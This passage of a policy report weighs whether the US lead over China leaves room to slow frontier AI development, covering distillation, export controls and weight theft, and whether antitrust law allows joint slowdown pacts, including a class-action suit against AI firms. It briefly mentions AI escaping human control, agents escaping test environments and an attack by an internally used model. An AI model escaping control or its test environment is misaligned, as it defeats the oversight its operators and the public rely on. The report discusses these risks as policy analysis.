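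Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several strengths that some people suspect China has but benchmarks miss, and finds that most would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into computing power. Chinese researchers are also not leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

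The first premise is therefore true, in the sense that China is only months behind. Whether that rules out a slowdown depends on how long the slowdown would last.

### How much delay the lead could pay for

In his September essay, which Qian quotes on this point, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, but that if they slow down by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

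If China's progress does not change at all, each month of American delay uses up one month of lead. In the same essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A lead of 4 months would cover a third of a one-year delay, and a lead of 8 months would cover two thirds. A lead of 12 months would cover the whole year, but only half of a two-year delay. Using the whole lead would leave the United States level with China, so a government that wanted to keep 4 months in reserve could delay by only 0, 4 or 8 months, respectively.

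A partial slowdown can last longer than the lead it uses up. Companies working at half speed lose one month of progress every two months, so a lead of 8 months would last them 16. If every American company lost six weeks of progress, as Anthropic might through its postponed training run, the country would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The common rule in Gan's model lengthened the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months, a delay of 51 months, which is far longer than any estimate of the lead.

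If China keeps its pace, the American lead allows several months of caution but probably not the year or two that Amodei wanted. A longer slowdown might be possible if China could not keep up that pace.

### Whether China would keep its pace

Chinese companies make part of their progress by learning from American models. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the replies. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model experiments until it finds out how to reach a goal. Distillation saves much of this effort because a follower can copy the resulting skill from the model's output without repeating the experiments. When DeepSeek trained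 a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. That month the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to KPBS. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

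The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies catch up. By ChinaTalk's account, it finds that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, though the evidence for this is scarce. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies gain more than this from following, because they can also wait for training data to become cheaper and use methods that American companies have already shown to work.

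If this is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, without any agreement. If each month of delay by American companies sets Chinese progress back by a fraction f of a month, the lead shrinks by only 1 − f months for each month of delay. A lead of L months therefore allows a delay of L/(1 − f) months before China catches up. The table applies this formula to three possible leads.

| Current lead | China does not slow (f = 0) | China slows a third as much (f = 1/3) | China slows half as much (f = 1/2) | China slows two thirds as much (f = 2/3) |
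|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |

With an 8-month lead, the United States could slow down by Amodei's one year without falling behind if China slowed by a third as much, and by two years if China slowed by two thirds as much. Nobody has measured this fraction, f, and it might not stay constant. A Chinese company that ran out of American advances to copy might put more effort into its own. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned its AI division from distilling other developers' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead.

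The form of the slowdown also matters. If American companies keep developing models but release them six months later, Chinese companies must wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen. Some people concerned mainly with military strength also want delayed release. Elbaum, for example, proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before the public gets them. But delaying release does little about the dangers of models that companies use internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Limiting research would address those dangers but would reduce the American lead more.

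American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that customers who use Claude for programming still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, which a competitor can copy and check by running tests.

Successful defences against distillation would lengthen the American lead but also make China less dependent on the American pace, so L would rise while f fell. By the Institute for Progress's figures, ending distillation completely would eventually produce a lead of 13 months, which would allow 13 months of delay even if f were zero. A lead of 6.5 months with an f of one half would allow the same delay. Blocking distillation therefore may not add as much time for pacing as the longer lead suggests, though it makes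 the available time more certain.

### Whether China would agree to slow down

A deliberate Chinese slowdown is much less likely. Amodei himself thinks a global agreement on pace is "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In Beijing's first response to his essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", though he also said all parties should work together on AI.

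Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to start a dialogue on AI. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They scheduled the next exchange for November. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

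None of this commits either country to a slower pace, and even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

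In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China, both to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. They also recommend developing technology to verify agreements between parties that do not trust each other. A Chinese promise to slow down would not answer the administration's objection if the United States could not check that China was keeping it.

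### Chips and stolen models

The United States tries to keep its lead mainly through export controls. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and restricts exports of the equipment for making them. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, a policy paper that Anthropic published in May cites a forecast that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, will reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

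The controls have leaked badly at times. In his 2025 essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. The AI chips made from these dies have about as much total computing power as a million Nvidia H100s. Heim also explains that good Chinese models do not prove the controls have failed, because a country with few chips can concentrate them on one excellent model but cannot train and run as many models as a country with plenty. His prediction that China would match American models in 2025 was premature by Epoch's measure.

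Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting American chips in foreign data centres, which didn't require importing any. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, although American-headquartered recipients are exempt if they report monthly.

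How strictly Washington enforces the controls depends on its other business with Beijing. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres rely on Chinese components. Trump has also been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In November he suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). In practice, the administration gives up some of its lead for the sake of trade, so it does not treat every month of that lead as essential.

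The compute advantage also gives a rough idea of how much a domestic limit on compute would shorten the American lead. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies could then halve their research compute and lose about three months of that lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, in which case halving it would lose them about four to seven months. On either estimate, this kind of slowdown would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it.

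Theft could erase the lead much faster than any of these policies. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. Distillation, by contrast, reproduces only some of a model's abilities. Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft as part of pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Delaying a model's release does not protect its weights, which are already on the company's servers, and it gives thieves more time to steal them while the model is still ahead of every Chinese model. A company could reduce that risk by using the delay to improve its security.

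### Whether the United States could recover a lost lead

In most industries a company or country that falls behind can catch up, and Chinese AI developers have repeatedly done so. The case for treating AI differently depends on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems take over most AI research, the first country where this happens may progress so much faster that no other country can ever catch up.

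In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a government that drops safety rules to move faster gains only a brief advantage. The same applies to a Chinese lead, because most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to use, and American companies, which have far more compute, could learn from them.

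However, followers have caught up in the past because leaders sold access to their best models or published them. If the Chinese government believed it had a decisive system, it could order the developer to keep it secret. And if self-improvement compounded, the history of rapid catching up would be a poor guide to the future.

The third premise is therefore most plausible if AI improves itself very quickly, which is also when Amodei thinks haste is most dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, notices a related contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he turns to China, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

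### Whether losing the lead is worse than the danger of speed

Suppose that a delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by a percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by b points. If C is the harm from a catastrophe and H the harm from a Chinese lead, the delay is worthwhile when

a × C > b × H

Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a Chinese lead in AI should accept a delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, provided it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by less than 10 points. A delay much shorter than the current US lead raises that chance only slightly, but the chance rises steeply once the delay is long enough to use up the lead. Rivalry with China is therefore a much stronger objection to a two-year slowdown than to a three-month one.

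Amodei has a high estimate of H. He writes, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-run drones. He adds that they would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If so, losing the lead would also raise the chance of catastrophe, which could cancel some of the benefit of a delay.

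Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei is too quick to infer military domination from a better model. Besides the model, a country needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and organised military units before it can field AI drones. He asks which capability the leading country would have, whether it would work reliably outside a test and how long the other side would take to counter it. These questions are hard to answer for a six-month lead, which may be shorter than the time an army needs to put a new weapon into service.

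The race could also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. There is already some sign of this in China's state-run *Global Times*, which described his essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

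Situational Awareness, by contrast, argues that the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution for fear of the other, so every additional month of lead makes the world safer. A longer lead does give American companies room to be careful, but it could also frighten Beijing into acting early. The existing evidence is not enough to tell which effect would be larger.

A lead makes anyone safer only if the leader is eventually willing to give some of it up by slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer, though the implicit one was that a larger lead is always better. If so, no lead will ever be large enough, and officials can use "get ahead first" as an argument against every limit on speed. A government that intended to use its lead for safety could avoid this by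 deciding beforehand how many months of the lead to keep in reserve and what evidence of danger would justify using the rest.

### National champions

A national champion is a company that a government favours because it represents the country against foreign rivals. Large AI companies and their investors have used this idea to argue against regulation and antitrust enforcement at home. Abiri quotes 2025 submissions to the US government in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google said that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. Transformer quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar argument in 2025, but Congress did not enact the ban.

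Unlike the China objection, the national-champion argument depends on the premise that shielding these companies from domestic rules lengthens the American lead. The evidence for this is weak. The lead depends heavily on chips, which several competing American companies have in large numbers, and none of the estimates above attributes it to lenient antitrust enforcement. A safety requirement that delays a company by two weeks is also far less disruptive than a court order to break it up. If size alone decided the contest, the logical policy would be to merge the companies into one national project, but few of their executives are asking for that.

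Abiri goes further and claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, which forced manufacturers to find cleaner methods that sometimes turned out to be profitable. A rule meant to slow AI research is unlikely to have the same effect. The claim is more convincing for testing standards and liability law.

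Companies that favour pacing have interests too. Chinese models are often much cheaper than Anthropic's, so Anthropic stands to gain commercially from the export controls and distillation laws it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China on faith and disregarding contrary evidence. However, Anthropic's own measures against distillation might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. That is a real sacrifice, although the measures also protect the company's most valuable product from imitators.

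## Antitrust law on agreements to slow down

Even if the lead over China leaves room for a slowdown of several months, an agreement between American companies to slow down could violate antitrust law. A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but if two companies promise each other to do so, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies, and a court may refuse to consider their safety reasons.

### What counts as an agreement

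Section 1 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so a violation requires an agreement between at least two companies. They do not have to sign anything or meet in private. The Supreme Court looks for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, which a jury may infer from how the companies behaved. Similar behaviour is not enough on its own, because competitors often react alike to the same conditions. The Court therefore held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement.

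This leaves some room for pacing without an exemption. Two companies probably do not violate Section 1 if they hold back only because they are watching each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and neither promises anything. But companies giving up billions of dollars in revenue will want assurances from their rivals, and an exchange of assurances is an agreement.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

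Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

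Under the per se rule, courts skip this analysis for a few kinds of agreement that almost always do harm. Holland & Knight traces the rule to *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) and lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants cannot justify it, so the choice of rule often decides the case.

A joint pause looks like an output restriction because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court explained that output restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. The companies could reply that they would sell as many subscriptions as before, only to older models, which does distinguish a pause from a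 cartel that cuts production to raise prices. However, competition also covers quality and innovation, and a subscriber who gets a better model in September instead of March is worse off.

The companies' better argument is that judges normally reserve the per se rule for practices they know well, and no court has judged a pact to delay dangerous research. Even if the companies avoid the per se rule, they might still lose. In the *NCAA* case, the Court declined to apply it to limits on televised college football because a sports league needs some common rules to have a product to sell. But it struck the limits down after examining them more closely.

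### Why public safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most serious obstacle to a safety defence. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, hasty work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so competitors could not defend a restraint by proving that competition in their own trade was dangerous.

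The Court reached this result under the rule of reason, so AI companies would need to do more than persuade a court to apply that rule. Under it, courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition and do not weigh competition against other values. The racing argument, that rivalry leads to dangerous haste, has the same form as the argument the Court rejected.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants and agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within weeks. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been too low and that the increase had improved the defence of poor people, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. It compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which applies even to a driver who would have harmed nobody.

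The lawyers were raising their own pay, whereas a company that pauses may lose money. A court might count that difference somewhat in the AI companies' favor, but it would also notice that companies can profit from a joint slowdown, for example by spending less on computing power while their subscription prices stay the same.

Felstead also suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The harm to outsiders distinguishes AI less than it seems to, since the people under a badly designed bridge are not party to the engineer's contract either. The size of the possible harm is new. Nothing in the 1978 opinion suggests that a large enough danger would change the answer, though the justices were not considering a danger to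 millions of people.

### The argument that preventing a catastrophe protects output

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that agreements that prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary-restraints doctrine protects them. He made the argument in a LinkedIn post described in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

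Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, a restraint is lawful if it serves a legitimate collaboration and is reasonably necessary to it. When someone sells a bakery and promises not to open another next door, the promise restrains trade, but without it the buyer would not pay for the bakery's goodwill. *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) uses the doctrine to separate efficient AI partnerships from unlawful coordination. The doctrine would probably protect two companies that test an unreleased model together and agree not to release it until the test is over.

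Lawrence's argument avoids part of the engineers' mistake because he claims that the restraint increases output, which antitrust law protects. For example, if the AI market would otherwise last ten years, a joint pause that removes six months of output would reduce the total by 5 percent. If a catastrophe would end the market, the pause would still raise expected output if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 5 percentage points.

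The arithmetic is sound, but it has two weaknesses as a legal defence. The companies would have to prove that their agreement reduced the risk, and experts disagree about how large the risk is. They would also have to explain why a catastrophe was likely without the agreement, and if they blamed competition, they would be repeating the argument that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978.

The ancillary-restraints doctrine has a different limit, since it applies only to a restraint that serves a collaboration. A joint programme of safety research might qualify as a collaboration, but a bare promise to go slower does not, because the arrangement contains nothing else. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by how they described their plan, and that they could have stressed the joint development of safety protocols, with slower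 releases as a consequence. That description would help only if it were accurate, because a court would look past the wording if the protocols were a pretext for the delay.

### Four agreements tested against the law

No court has ruled on any of the agreements in this table, so the outcomes are predictions from the cases above.

| Agreement | Rule a court would probably apply | Probable outcome |
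|---|---|---|
| Share data on vulnerabilities | Rule of reason | Lawful, if the companies share only technical data |
| Adopt a common safety test | Rule of reason | Lawful, if each company decides what to do about its own results |
| Pause only if rivals verifiably pause | Unsettled, with a serious risk of the per se rule | Probably unlawful as a bare promise, more defensible if a failed test triggers it |
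| Cap training compute | Probably the per se rule | Unlawful |

If Google discovered a way for AI agents to escape their test environment and sent OpenAI and Anthropic a description and a fix, all three companies' products would become safer and no company would give up any freedom to compete. In a briefing republished on Mondaq, a law firm writes that sharing information about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques is closest to the cybersecurity sharing that federal agencies already accept.

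A company that tells rivals about a vulnerability in an unreleased model may also reveal what the model can do and when it will be released. Exchanging such information can break antitrust law even if no company promises to restrict anything. Arnold & Porter (2026) describes a case in which turkey producers allegedly exchanged confidential price data through a service called Agri Stats and used it to cut the supply of birds. The Justice Department filed a statement in that case in March without taking a position on the merits. An AI evaluator who told each company how far its rivals had progressed could create a similar problem. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic examined only publicly released models in their joint evaluation of 2025.

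A shared test for AI models is a technical standard, and companies in many industries write standards together. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, argues that collaboration on AI can promote competition, and that the question is whether it leads to restricted output, coordinated prices, exclusion or less innovation. A shared test of how well models can hack computers does none of this if each company decides for itself how to act on its score. But if the companies promise to withhold every model that fails, they have agreed on when to release products. The certification checkpoint that Holland & Knight imagines would be such an agreement if the companies imposed it on one another.

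A test can also exclude competitors, for instance if only the largest companies can afford it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment against the company.

The third agreement, to pause only if rivals verifiably do, resembles what Anthropic proposed in June. A public statement of willingness to pause is not an agreement if nobody accepts it, but it still carries some risk because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has its own power to challenge invitations to collude. The FTC once used that power over remarks a chief executive made on an earnings call. If the rivals accept, the promises depend on each other, which makes the agreement easy to prove.

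The legal risk of a pause could still depend on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it and resume when the models meet safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but if all of them sign a formal agreement, they risk the per se rule. He finds it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Even under that arrangement, one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

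Felstead also points out that an effective pause needs firm commitments, notices between the companies, verification and penalties for cheating, and that each of these helps a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed and what they agreed to.

A cap on training compute would be the hardest of the four to defend. The companies could argue that it limits only an input and leaves them free to compete by using their compute more efficiently. But compute strongly affects how good a model can be, so the cap resembles an agreement between manufacturers on how many machines each may run. The cap would also apply whether or not anyone had found a danger, and it would not support any joint project. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for any pact to slow innovation.

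### The carmakers that agreed not to compete on emissions

In 2021, the European Commission punished an agreement that limited only the quality of products, not their price or quantity. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings on a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Over about five years, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also let one another know that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million (about $1 billion). Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

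The US Justice Department applied the same idea in 1969, when it sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. It settled the case with a court order against such agreements.

The European case is a warning to AI companies that meet to discuss safety engineering. They could agree that each will devote at least 5 percent of its compute to safety research, which would leave any company free to do more. But if they also agreed that none would exceed 5 percent, they would be repeating what the carmakers did. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the Antitrust Division, warns in Clubic that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to charges of quality-fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products.

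The case is weaker as a precedent against pacing itself. European decisions do not bind American courts, and the carmakers held back technology that would have reduced harm, whereas AI companies that pace would hold back capabilities that might cause it. But the case undercuts the defence that a slowdown is harmless because customers can buy as much as before. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and joint work on software. Those parts are more like sharing vulnerability data or writing a common test than limiting the speed of development.

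### What protection companies already have

Companies that want to cooperate on safety can already reduce their legal risk in several ways, but none reliably protects a private agreement on the pace of development.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of their venture, the Act also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss instead of three times that amount. Companies that win in court can sometimes recover their legal fees. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, since the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. But the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could protect a joint safety laboratory but probably not a joint pause.

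A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review. The company describes a plan in advance, and the department states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has offered a meeting to any frontier AI company with a concern. Like other agency guidance, a favourable letter would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

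Companies face less antitrust risk when they share vulnerability data. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, they meant technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures. They did not mean information about prices, output or strategic plans, so the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in applying its wording to AI safety research but considers this uncertain. The Act is temporary, so its protection depends on Congress renewing it.

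Competitors have the most freedom when they petition the government. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, they may jointly ask for a law even if they want it in order to restrict competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore draft a bill together that caps training compute for every company, but they could not agree to stop training until Congress passed it. The Court refused to protect a boycott by trial lawyers who also wanted something from a government, because they were using the boycott itself to get it. If Congress did impose a limit, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

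Officials cannot exempt an agreement from antitrust law by informally approving it. In *Socony*, oil companies claimed that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave no immunity, because Congress had provided a formal procedure and the companies had not used it. By the same reasoning, a president's request that AI companies slow down would not make their agreement to do so lawful. Immunity would need a statutory basis, such as the one the Defense Production Act provides for some agreements.

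### The missing guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidance for companies on working with competitors in 2000 and withdrew it in December 2024 as out of date. On 23 February 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into a replacement, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

The old guidelines would have been of limited use to frontier AI companies anyway. They presumed a collaboration lawful if its participants together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a submission to the inquiry by the think tank ITIF. The leading AI companies' combined share is probably higher. The presumption also applied only to agreements judged under the rule of reason, so it would not have covered a naked restriction on output.

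The responses to the inquiry differ on whether AI deserves special treatment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The law firm Wiley reports in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* that state attorneys general opposed exceptions for particular industries and wanted the rule of reason to remain the main test for collaborations other than naked restraints. Their view matters because they can sue regardless of what the federal agencies decide.

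By September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance specifically on AI safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in mid-November, contributors were still debating whether companies needed clearer guidance or whether existing law was enough.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit over pacing came six days after Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in San Francisco, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times their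 loss).

The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. They cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. A day later, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

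The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They argue in the complaint that antitrust law does not let competitors decide together "that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which is the principle of the engineers' case.

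The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weaker than their legal argument. Praising an essay does not amount to promising to follow it, and Altman had promised only embedded evaluators, while Musk doubted that research would slow. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by employees, but the employees were asking the government to act, which the plaintiffs consider lawful. Lehane's remark may be more useful to them, because it points to private contacts that they could investigate if the case proceeds. Much would then depend on whether the companies had discussed only safety methods or also their timetables.

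Proving a loss would be difficult too. Under the per se rule, plaintiffs don't have to show harm to the market, but they must still show that the agreement injured them. They would have to estimate how much better today's models would have been without it, even though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in the two months after the suit began. But even a small loss per customer would lead to large damages. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 20 million people for a year, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after trebling.

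The prospect of an antitrust suit can discourage companies from even some collaborations that a court would eventually allow. Felstead writes that a company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, follow-on class actions and suits by the states, whatever the final verdict.

The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. As of 19 November, according to Legal 500, the judge had not yet decided the main question of whether AI companies may voluntarily agree to slow down.

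## The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Careful drafting and favorable guidance can reduce the legal risk of a joint slowdown, but only Congress can remove it. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. In a passage that Huamani quotes, he added that officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

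Taken literally, this would help him little, because an agency's waiver would not bind customers or states. Conversations about safety are also the least risky part of his plan, under which companies would also limit the rate of progress together. By October the companies were apparently asking for more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

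OpenAI's Lehane, who saw no need for a waiver, pointed out that airlines have long helped one another with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But he was talking about safety work, and the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also appeared to concern safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore disagree less about a waiver than they seem to.

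Before the problem became news, Felstead (2025) considered in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* how antitrust policy could allow joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources while keeping its core principles. In March 2026, Felstead wrote that policymakers already had the tools to relieve the companies' fear of liability.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

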